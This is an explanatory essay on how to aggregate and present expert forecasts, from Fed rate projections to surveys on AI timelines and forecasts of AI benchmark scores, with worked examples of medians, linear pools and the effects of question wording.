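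But with the costs in the table, the council eventually has to build one of the two walls. The low wall is the better choice only if the chance of a two-metre rise is below 40 percent, so a council that builds it is acting as if the chance were lower than that. If the panel doesn't combine its forecasts, the council has to weight them itself, and it probably knows less about ice than the panel does.

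Roger Cooke's method weights experts by their answers to test questions, using a calculation that anyone can inspect.

The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. An expert who is good at estimating last year's ice loss may be no better than her colleagues at judging whether an ice sheet will collapse in fifty years. If the rival models make the same predictions about everything that can be checked soon and differ only about the distant future, the test can identify overconfident experts but can't show which model is right. In that case the publisher should give each group's forecast first, then the weighted average for readers who need a single number.

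It is hard to tell whether disagreement at the Fed comes from different models because, as Bernanke notes, the spread of the projections also reflects participants' assumptions and their views about future shocks. Asking everyone to respond to the same scenarios would remove some differences in assumptions, so the remaining spread would better reflect differences between their models. The committee also combines its members' views by voting, which makes the median more useful there than on a panel of scientists, who can't decide the sea level by vote.

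### Choosing what to put first

No study has compared the Fed's present release with one that leads with the spread. The evidence on how markets respond, the experiments on how readers interpret charts, and some plain reasoning still support different choices for different purposes:

| What readers want to do | What to put first |
|---|---|
| Predict what a committee will soon decide | The median, with the number of members at, above and below it |
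| Learn how policymakers would respond to news | Individual forecasts under shared scenarios |
| Prepare for costly but less likely outcomes | A few scenarios with probabilities |
| Choose a policy when experts hold rival models | Each group's forecast, then a combined one |
| Get the best forecast on a question much like earlier ones | A combined distribution, weighted if past results justify it |

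The case for publishing less is strongest for distant dates. Markets showed no clear response to the Fed's most distant projections, though the study covered only 21 releases. A publisher could reasonably drop its most distant forecasts if its records showed that they were no more accurate than a simple rule's. The dots for nearer dates have been too informative to drop on the same grounds.

A publisher whose readers have several of these purposes, as the Fed's do, should decide in advance when its opening sentence will give the median and when it will give the split. Otherwise it may be tempted to choose whichever is more convenient. One simple rule is to lead with the median only when more than half the panel gave that answer. Of the Fed's year-end charts for March and June 2025 and for March, June and September 2026, only the September 2026 chart would pass, with 12 of 18 dots at the median.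 For figures given to a tenth of a point, such as inflation, the publisher could count everyone within a quarter of a point of the median.

Under this rule, the Fed's June 2026 release would have opened with something like "Nine of 18 policymakers expect to raise interest rates this year, eight expect no change and one expects a cut." The September release would have begun, "Twelve of 18 policymakers expect to raise interest rates once more this year." Both sentences are as short as a median headline, and neither implies that the committee has agreed on a rate that nobody chose.

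## Publishing forecasts of when an AI capability will arrive

Panels that forecast AI could rarely lead with a median under the rule that more than half the members must have given it, because members' dates are often decades apart and sometimes much further. In October 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how many years it would be until there was a 50 percent chance that machines could do every human occupation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the raw answers had a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years.

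A forecast date can't be earlier than today, but it has no upper limit. A few respondents entered enormous numbers, which made the mean useless. The mean of the Fed's dots doesn't have this problem, because no policymaker there favors an interest rate that extreme.

Some forecasters answer "never", and others think the event has already happened. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent (23 people) said AGI already existed and 3.9 percent (4 people) said nobody could build it. The respondents presumably all know roughly what current AI systems can do, so the 23 must differ from the rest mainly over what counts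 as AGI.

A form that asks when an AI capability will arrive therefore needs an "already happened" box as well as a "never" box. The publisher can count "already happened" as earlier than any date, just as it counts "never" as later than any date.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them.

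Each respondent gets one of two versions. A *fixed-probability question* names three probabilities, 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asks for the number of years until each is reached. A *fixed-year question* names three periods, 10, 20 and 40 years, and asks for the probability of arrival within each. Both versions produce three points on a graph of probability against time, but the points are in different places, so AI Impacts cannot average them directly. It proceeds in three steps:

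1. Fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. The surveys have used the gamma distribution, whose curve *F*(*t*) gives the probability of arrival within *t* years and depends on two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. A computer picks the two numbers that make the sum of (*p* − *F*(*t*))² over the person's three points as small as possible, where *p* is the probability at each point.
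2. Average the heights of all the curves at each year. (This is a linear pool.)
3. Read off the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent.

In 2023 the median answers to the fixed-probability version were 5 years for a 10 percent chance, 20 years for 50 percent and 50 years for 90 percent. If one person gave all three answers, a gamma curve would fit them closely, because it can pass through 10 percent at 5 years, 50 percent at 20 and 88 percent at 50.

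Other people's answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98 percent. He refitted everyone's answers with curves that pass through all three points, and the averaged curve hardly moved. Bad fits are a serious problem for anyone who publishes individual curves, though they apparently have little effect on the centre.

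The gamma curve also always climbs towards 100 percent, so the method eventually gives a date even for respondents who suspect the capability will never arrive. For the question about occupations, the averaged curve reaches 20 percent in 2051, 50 percent in 2110 and 80 percent in 2843. The 2843 date is not a sound basis for planning, because it comes from extending fitted curves centuries past the points that respondents supplied.

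Earlier charts of these results also had a narrow 95 percent band around the averaged curve. That band shows only sampling error, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, so Adamczewski's band contains the middle half of them.

Even specialists can describe survey results loosely. In 2023, the survey's 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), calls this a "median estimate", but 2047 is the year an average of curves reaches 50 percent, which need not be the median of anybody's answers. The same review reports that one-quarter of the experts in another survey gave an 81 percent chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved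 problems in mathematics, by 2040. This presumably means that a quarter gave 81 percent or more.

### Three forecasters and three centres

A small invented panel shows how far apart the possible centres can be. Three forecasters give the probability that an AI capability will have arrived by three dates, and the year in which their own probability reaches 50 percent:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | 50 percent year |
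|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 90% | 2030 |
| B | 30% | 50% | 65% | 2035 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 20% | 2060 |
| Average | 28% | 47% | 58% | |

The median of the three years is 2035, and their mean is 6,125 / 3, or about 2042. The averaged curve rises from 46.7 percent in 2035 to 58.3 percent in 2040. If it rises evenly, it crosses 50 percent after (50 − 46.7) / (58.3 − 46.7) × 5 = 1.4 years, in about 2036.

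Suppose C changes her 50 percent year from 2060 to 2160 but keeps her probabilities up to 2040 the same. The median stays at 2035 and the averaged curve still crosses 50 percent in 2036, but the mean jumps to 2075. Because one forecaster can move the mean year this far, a publisher shouldn't print it.

If C thinks the capability will never arrive and gives 0 percent for every date, the median is still 2035. The average falls to 43.3 percent for 2035 and 51.7 percent for 2040, so the averaged curve now crosses 50 percent in 2039. It can never rise above 67 percent, and so never reaches 80 percent, which is a fair description of a panel on which one member in three expects the capability never to arrive.

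The median year is when a forecaster in the middle of the panel thinks the chance reaches one half, while the averaged curve gives the chance for a reader who trusts all the forecasters equally. Adamczewski also tried taking the median probability in each year instead of the average. In the table this gives 30, 50 and 65 percent, and it crosses 50 percent in 2035, the same year as the median of the dates. He prefers this method because the two results agree, though he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. It always makes the panel look surer than averaging does, and with this panel it reproduces B's forecast and discards A's and C's.

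The choice matters most when opinions fall into two clusters. Adamczewski used respondents' curves to plot the probability they gave to every occupation being automated by 2080 or 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent. An average of around one half would describe very few respondents.

### The same question asked two ways

Researchers who answered the fixed-year version in 2023 were much more cautious than those who answered the fixed-probability version. These are the median answers for high-level machine intelligence:

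| Given a probability, asked for the years | Given the years, asked for a probability |
|---|---|
| 10% chance: 5 years | Within 10 years: 10% |
| 50% chance: 20 years | Within 20 years: 30% |
| 90% chance: 50 years | Within 40 years: 50% |

The typical answer gives a 50% chance by 2043 on the left and by 2063 on the right. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, according to its methods *FAQ*, so the two groups can't differ much in what they know. The forecast therefore shifts by about twenty years depending on which number the form supplied.

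The pattern also holds for narrower questions. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50 percent. Of those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, 85 percent answered 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has firmly established why the two versions of the question get different answers. Respondents may take the numbers on the form as hints. Someone asked for the year that matches "90 percent" may accept that the event is nearly certain to happen at some point and look for a date, while someone asked for the chance "within 10 years" is free to write a small number. It isn't clear which version better reflects what respondents believe.

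Some questions are less sensitive to how they are asked. In 2023 AI Impacts asked in four different ways about the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Three versions had a median of 5 percent and the fourth 10 percent. A publisher can find out how sensitive a question is only by asking it in more than one way.

### Tasks and occupations

A second pair of wordings in the surveys produced a larger gap. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every *task*, which the surveys call "high-level machine intelligence". Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, put the 50 percent dates at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

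This is very hard to make sense of. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. If anything, they should be able to do every occupation before they can do every task.

The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to forecast dates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about which jobs are hardest to automate may well give a later date. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. These differences could explain some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it.

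The gap has appeared in every round. The table gives the 50 percent dates, with the 2016 date for occupations worked out from the 122 years in that survey's paper:

| When researchers answered | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2022 date for tasks comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio that gives 2059 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

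Since 2022 the forecast dates for tasks and occupations have both moved earlier in each round, which makes the direction of change more believable than either date. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the forecast for occupations moved 26 years later while the one for tasks moved a year earlier, so if a publisher had asked only one of the questions, the change it reported would have depended on which one it chose.

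The respondents also changed. For the 2016 survey, the researchers invited people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. For the newest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts used.

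The answers were 21 months old when the results came out. Readers who saw "2042" in September 2026 could easily have thought it was researchers' current forecast. Dots can mislead people once they are a few weeks old, and AI capabilities have been changing quickly, so an AI survey should give the date of the answers in its headline, not in its methods section.

### One headline or two

AI Impacts reports its forecasts for tasks and occupations separately. Adamczewski thinks this fails in practice, because readers remember one number and will choose the one they like. He looked at the first 20 articles on Google Scholar that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

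He would combine the two sets of answers with equal weight. His median method then gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. In a short summary he would leave out the 2073 date and write that full automation is unlikely (20 percent) by 2048 but probable (80 percent) by 2103. With more room he would add that the experts disagreed, with the middle half of them giving chances from 1 to 60 percent for 2048.

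Giving two dates with their probabilities is clearly better than giving one. Readers can see straight away that the experts are unsure, and it takes only a few more words. Seven articles are a small sample, but they show that printing two results in a paper doesn't get both quoted.

Combining the wordings is harder to defend. No group of respondents was asked a question to which 2073 is the answer, and the date would change if AI Impacts added a third wording. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also differ a great deal, so anyone who objects to merging should object to that too. He has a point about consistency, but the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions refer to the same event, whereas the two wordings cover tasks and occupations, and a reader may care about only one of them.

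A publisher can get most of the benefit by putting both dates in one sentence that is hard to cut: "Researchers gave an even chance of arrival by 2042 or by 2098, depending on whether we asked about tasks or occupations." A journalist could still quote only one date, but would have to remove the clause showing that the date depends on the question.

If people's answers depend this much on wording, part of what looks like disagreement between experts comes from the questionnaire. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on these dates is unstable, or not really defined. A publisher can check how much wording matters by comparing the spread among people who saw the same version with the spread among everyone. For high-level machine intelligence, the spread is wide even within one version. Among those asked when it would have an even chance of arriving, the middle 70 percent of answers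 ranged from 7 to 50 years.

### Medians that assume the event happens

Another way to deal with "never" is to ask two questions, whether the event will happen before some limit and when it will happen, assuming it does. Answers to the second give a *conditional median*. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that its median expert saw an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. The median date, assuming AGI arrives by then, was 2050.

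It is tempting to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the two answers together imply something less:

chance by 2050 = chance before 2100 × chance by 2050 if it arrives before 2100 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

A forecaster with these views gives AGI less than a 50 percent chance of existing by 2050. Her unconditional median is the year by which the second factor reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 percent. The report's two figures don't determine that year. If her remaining probability were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, the median would be about 2062. If more of that probability came early, the median could be in the 2050s. A forecaster who saw less than a 50 percent chance of AGI before 2100 would have an unconditional median after 2100, or none.

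This calculation holds for one forecaster with both views. It is only a rough guide for a panel, whose two medians may come from different people, as the Fed's can. Take three invented experts:

| | Chance before 2100 | Median date if it arrives | Chance by 2050 if it arrives | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2035 | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 2060 | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |
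| Median | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the panel's medians gives 40 percent, but multiplying each expert's own answers gives three results with a median of 24 percent and an average of 43 percent. A similar difference, in either direction, could lie behind the Institute's figures of 80 percent and 2050. A publisher with the individual answers can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median or average.

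The Institute set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also asked for the chance that *most panel members will agree* that AGI exists. The question can therefore be settled even if no test can settle it, but the answer is partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

The Institute has had to correct a result of this kind before. In an earlier survey, it asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. A comment under *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* says that the Institute, after criticism, stopped presenting the answer as a plain probability. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panel members will choose that scenario. A predicted share is very different from a probability,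 because if every expert were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose the scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

### A crowd, a small group and named authors

Unlike the surveys, Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and forecast, lets users draw a full probability distribution over possible dates. They can put some of the probability beyond the last date on the scale, which allows for the possibility that the capability never arrives. Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, ranks these forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (*n*), and averages the distributions, giving the forecast in position *k* a weight proportional to *e* raised to the power √*k*.

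With 100 forecasters, the newest has a weight of *e*¹⁰. The twentieth newest, in position 81, has a weight of *e*⁹, a bit over a third as much, and the oldest has about a ten-thousandth of the newest's weight. This weighting keeps the forecast current without asking everyone to return, but the date can also move because of who visited the site recently.

The site shows the median of the combined distribution, the dates that enclose its middle half, and a graph of how these have changed. The range between those dates reflects both disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. Readers can't separate the two because the site doesn't show other users' individual forecasts.

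Metaculus has also run concurrent questions on AGI with quite different standards. One asks about a "weakly general" system, judged by a few tests such as an exam and an old video game. Another also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. "The Metaculus date for AGI" is therefore ambiguous unless the question is identified.

Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions, has published individual members' answers about AGI beside the combined figure. For a group that size, this is better than publishing only a summary, because readers can see whether one person is responsible for an early average and can calculate the median or any other measure of the centre. But members of such a small group may have persuaded one another, and one person joining or leaving can shift the group's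 date by years.

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts under its authors' names. Two or three forecasters don't need a median, and they can explain exactly what changed between updates.

| Publisher | Who forecasts | Main figure | What readers see of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Over a thousand researchers | Year when an averaged curve reaches 50 percent | Some anonymous curves |
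| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel and others | Medians, some of them conditional | Mostly summary figures |
| Metaculus | Anyone who registers | Median of a combined distribution that favours recent forecasts | Nothing on individual dates |
| Samotsvety | A small group | Combined forecast | Each member's answer |
| AI Futures Project | Named authors | Each author's own date | Everything the author chooses to explain |

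### A new definition or a new opinion

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead published the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. One of them had changed his forecast and also loosened his criterion for the capability. The change needed explaining because an easier criterion brings the date forward even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

Suppose a forecaster expects the length of software project that AI can complete to double every four months. In January he defines the capability as having arrived when AI can complete projects that take a person a year. In April he lowers the threshold to a month. The new threshold is 12 times lower, or 3.6 doublings, so his date moves about 14 months earlier even though his view of AI progress hasn't changed.

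When both things change at once, the publisher needs the forecast under each definition. In this invented case the forecaster started with the strict criterion and ended with the loose one:

| | Strict criterion | Loose criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Date given in January | 2032 | 2030 |
| Date given in April | 2030 | 2029 |

The headline would show a three-year move, from 2032 to 2029. In the strict column, his forecast moved by two years, so the new definition accounts for the third. In the loose column, it moved by only one year, so the definition accounts for two. There is no single correct split, because faster progress saves more time on a distant target than on a near one. Comparing the dates within either column is fair, but comparing 2032 with 2029 mixes his change of mind with the change in definition.

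Few people will have recorded in January what date they would have given under a definition they hadn't thought of yet. The publisher can still ask everyone in April for dates under both the old and new definitions, then report the change since January using the old one.

The event a panel is forecasting can change without anyone announcing it. If the form doesn't define "AGI", each member uses their own definition and may revise it whenever a new system comes out. Some make their definition stricter because a machine that passes an exam turns out to be less useful than they had imagined, and others loosen theirs. The median could stay the same for years while the event it refers to changes completely. The only protection is a written definition, with a named person or group to judge whether an AI system has met it.

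### A template for publishing dates

The example below uses an invented panel of 40 forecasters and a narrower capability than AGI. It puts probabilities for fixed years first, because those can include people who answered "never" and readers can soon check the earliest ones. The questionnaire should still ask for both dates and probabilities, so that the publisher can report how much the form of the question affected the answers. Splitting a panel much smaller than 40 between the two forms would leave too few people in each half, so it would be better to ask everyone both ways and let them reconcile their answers.

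> In March 2027 our panel gave a 24 percent chance that AI will be able to do all of a tax accountant's work by the end of 2030, and a 55 percent chance by the end of 2040.

| By the end of | Average probability | Middle half of the forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 24% | 5% to 40% |
| 2040 | 55% | 30% to 85% |
| 2060 | 76% | 60% to 97% |

> We asked when an AI system will first be able to do all the work of a tax accountant at least as well as a typical human accountant, and at no greater cost. We count the date this becomes possible, even if nobody uses the system. Three accountants named in the appendix will decide when it has happened. We invited 120 people, and 42 answered between 1 and 12 March. Two had no view. Of the other 40, two said it had already happened, which we counted as earlier than any date, and three said it never would, which we counted as later than any date. The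 median forecaster expects an even chance by 2037. The middle half of the forecasters gave dates from 2032 to 2052, a range that shows how far they disagree, not when the event will probably happen. We gave half the panel years and asked for probabilities, and their average forecast reaches 50 percent in 2042. We gave the other half probabilities and asked for years, and their average forecast reaches 50 percent in 2034. Thirty-one people also answered last year, when the definition required the system to meet clients in person. Under that definition, their median date moved from 2041 to 2039. Under this year's definition, which drops the requirement, it is 2038. None of these dates assumes that the event will happen. Every answer, without names, is in the accompanying file.

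## Publishing forecasts of AI benchmark scores and capability thresholds

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, so anyone can read off the score, whereas somebody has to judge when an AI system can do all of an accountant's work. A publisher can ask forecasters how high the best benchmark score will be on a given date and often check the answer within a year.

Asking how high the best benchmark score will be by a given date is closely related to asking when it will reach a given level. The best score to date can't go down, so the chance that it will be at least 80 percent at the end of 2027 equals the chance that it first reaches 80 percent by then. But most scores have an upper limit, whereas a date can be centuries away.

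### Ceilings and doublings

Forecasters can overlook a benchmark's maximum score even when the survey form describes it. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, gives a score of 1 for matching human experts and more for beating them. The highest possible scores on the seven problems average about 1.82, yet some people in a survey for 2025 forecast a higher score, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

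The highest achievable score can also be lower than the official maximum. In the same survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was 88 percent, and the best score was 80.9. Epoch AI found it puzzling that scores hadn't come closer to 90. A likely reason emerged in February 2026, when OpenAI audited 138 of the problems. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all 500 correctly might score only 84 percent.

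Other measures have no ceiling. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's *time horizon*, a measure introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve is a logistic one based on the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as

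*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon. For an 80 percent chance, (*t* / *h*)^*b* must equal one quarter. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80 percent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 percent ones, which makes *b* about 0.86. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about 3.2 hours. A question about "METR's time horizon" that leaves out the percentage is ambiguous, because the two horizons differ by a factor of about five.

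Horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so a chart of them needs a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height. The step from 1 to 2 hours takes up about 3 percent of the height of an ordinary axis from 0 to 32 hours, but a fifth of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 32 hours. The scale also affects averages. Forecasts of 2, 4 and 32 hours have a mean of 12.7 hours, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 6.3 hours. The median is 4 hours on either scale.

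### From threshold probabilities to a distribution

A publisher can also name several levels and ask forecasters for the chance of passing each. The probabilities must not rise with the level, because a model that has passed 32 hours has also passed 16. If every forecaster follows this rule and answers for every level, the panel's averages will follow it too, but they may not if some forecasters skip levels. For example, if one forecaster gives 90 and 80 percent for two levels, and another gives 20 percent for the lower level and skips the higher one, the average rises from 55 to 80 percent.

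Around the end of 2025, a METR employee informally polled colleagues about the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026. A comment on the prediction-market page Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* quotes the results, an average chance of 68 percent that it would exceed 16 hours and 29 percent that it would exceed 32. Subtraction turns these into a rough distribution:

| Longest 50 percent horizon | Chance |
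|---|---|
| 16 hours or less | 100 − 68 = 32% |
| More than 16 and up to 32 hours | 68 − 29 = 39% |
| More than 32 hours | 29% |

The median is in the middle row. Going from 68 percent down to 50 takes 18 of that row's 39 points, or 0.46 of the doubling from 16 to 32 hours, so the median is 16 × 2^0.46, about 22 hours. For anything outside the middle row, the publisher has to assume a shape for the distribution. A normal distribution on the logarithmic scale would put the middle 80 percent between about 9 and 53 hours and give a 6 percent chance of more than 64 hours. Those figures depend on the assumed shape because nobody in the poll answered a question about those durations. Asking about 4, 8, 64 and 128 hours as well would have tested that assumption.

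The poll was also very small. Twelve people answered the 16-hour question and ten answered the 32-hour one. If those ten were among the twelve, their average for 16 hours could have been anywhere from 62 to 82 percent, depending on the other two answers.

Both probabilities were conditional on METR reporting a number comparable to its existing ones, which respondents gave only about a 60 percent chance. The chance that METR would report a comparable horizon above 16 hours was therefore roughly 0.6 × 0.68, or 41 percent. METR would be most likely to stop reporting comparable numbers if models became too capable for its tasks to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people 8 hours or less. In many of the scenarios with the fastest progress, METR would therefore report no comparable number, so the 68 percent may understate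 the probability staff gave to AI being able to do 16-hour tasks.

In May 2026 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its own tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The poll had no rule for deciding whether "at least 16" counts as more than 16. Nobody can check the forecast for 32 hours unless METR finds a way to measure longer horizons.

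### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and asks participants five or six forecasting questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods and first three surveys. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. LEAP also surveys about 60 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

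Experts receive about $167 per survey and spend a median of 44 minutes on it. They give a probability for each event and usually give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecast for quantities such as benchmark scores. They also explain their forecasts in writing, and the Institute awards prizes for accuracy and for good reasoning.

The people who reply to the Institute's surveys differ from those it invites. Among the first survey's respondents, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8 percent of respondents, compared with 18 percent of those invited. The Institute weights the answers to correct for this, and the results barely change. Weighting can't correct the results, though, if the laboratory employees who reply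 hold different views from their colleagues who don't.

The Institute also drops any forecast whose three values are out of order. If a forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was below the existing record of 19 percent, the Institute raised it. These changes affect less than 1 percent of forecasts.

Published reports, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), give medians, the middle half of the forecasts, and often the top and bottom tenths. They also summarise the arguments of high and low forecasters, quoting them anonymously. Where members gave three values, the Institute also fits curves to those values and publishes a linear pool of the curves, much as AI Impacts does.

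A single question can therefore come with three ranges. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030:

| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 9% to 30% | The middle half of the experts' central forecasts |
| 9% to 28% | The median of the experts' low values to the median of their high values |
| 7.3% to 34.6% | The middle half of the linear pool |

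The first range shows disagreement, the second roughly indicates individual uncertainty, and the third combines the two. Across all questions of this type, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 percent of the variance to disagreement and 49 percent to individual uncertainty. The split depends partly on the fitted curves, because forecasters don't state how far their forecasts extend beyond the middle half. Asking them for their 10th and 90th percentiles would make the split depend less on the curves.

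Forecasters' written reasons can show that they interpreted the same question differently. When experts forecast the chance that AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 30 to 81 percent. People with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help as substantial assistance, while people with low ones read the phrase more strictly. In another survey, members read a question about AI in schools in opposite ways, and the Institute left the answers out of its analysis.

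### How the panel's benchmark forecasts have fared

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, the record had passed the public's median and made nearly nine-tenths of the growth, counted in doublings, that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

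Members who replied in the last three days could have seen the new record, so the medians may combine answers given before and after it. The Institute could separate the two groups by answer date.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The median expert also thought a model would have an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours during 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half to three years. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions separately and never compared them. The two medians may also come from different people. A form that calculated the growth rate implied by each member's answers would let them reconsider.

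The panel's coding forecast was further off. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

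However, the benchmark's problems change over time, and the 33 percent came from the set for the third quarter of 2025. A reader commented under the Institute's post that GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in this set. The median forecast of 14 percent equals about two problems. The reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so the gain over what AI could already do was smaller than the headline suggested.

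The best score on any set is also partly luck. If a model has a 25 percent chance of solving each problem, it has a 31 percent chance of solving at least five out of 15 (33 percent). Over four such sets, it has a 78 percent chance of doing so at least once. The Institute says 33 percent is now the minimum for its question, whatever models score on later sets.

A newer result suggests that LEAP's forecasts were also too low for mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath's first three tiers of difficulty to reach 75 percent by 2030. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the harder fourth tier.

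Comparing an outcome with the median doesn't show how badly the panel as a whole did. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 percent on the coding benchmark by 2030, so some members anticipated much faster progress than the median suggests. For each outcome, the publisher should report the share of members whose central forecast was lower, the share whose middle-half range contained it, and where it fell in the linear pool. Over many questions, about half the ranges should contain the outcome, and about a quarter of the outcomes should fall in the top quarter of the pool.

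The Institute's earlier research also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Repeated misses in one direction suggest a bias towards predicting slow progress. But they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because one unexpectedly good model can raise the scores on all the benchmarks.

### When the yardstick moves

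A benchmark result can change without any change in the AI. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026 cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, and earlier models' by less. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that different conventions for timing people could shift horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Its estimates would be longer if it counted someone giving up after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours.

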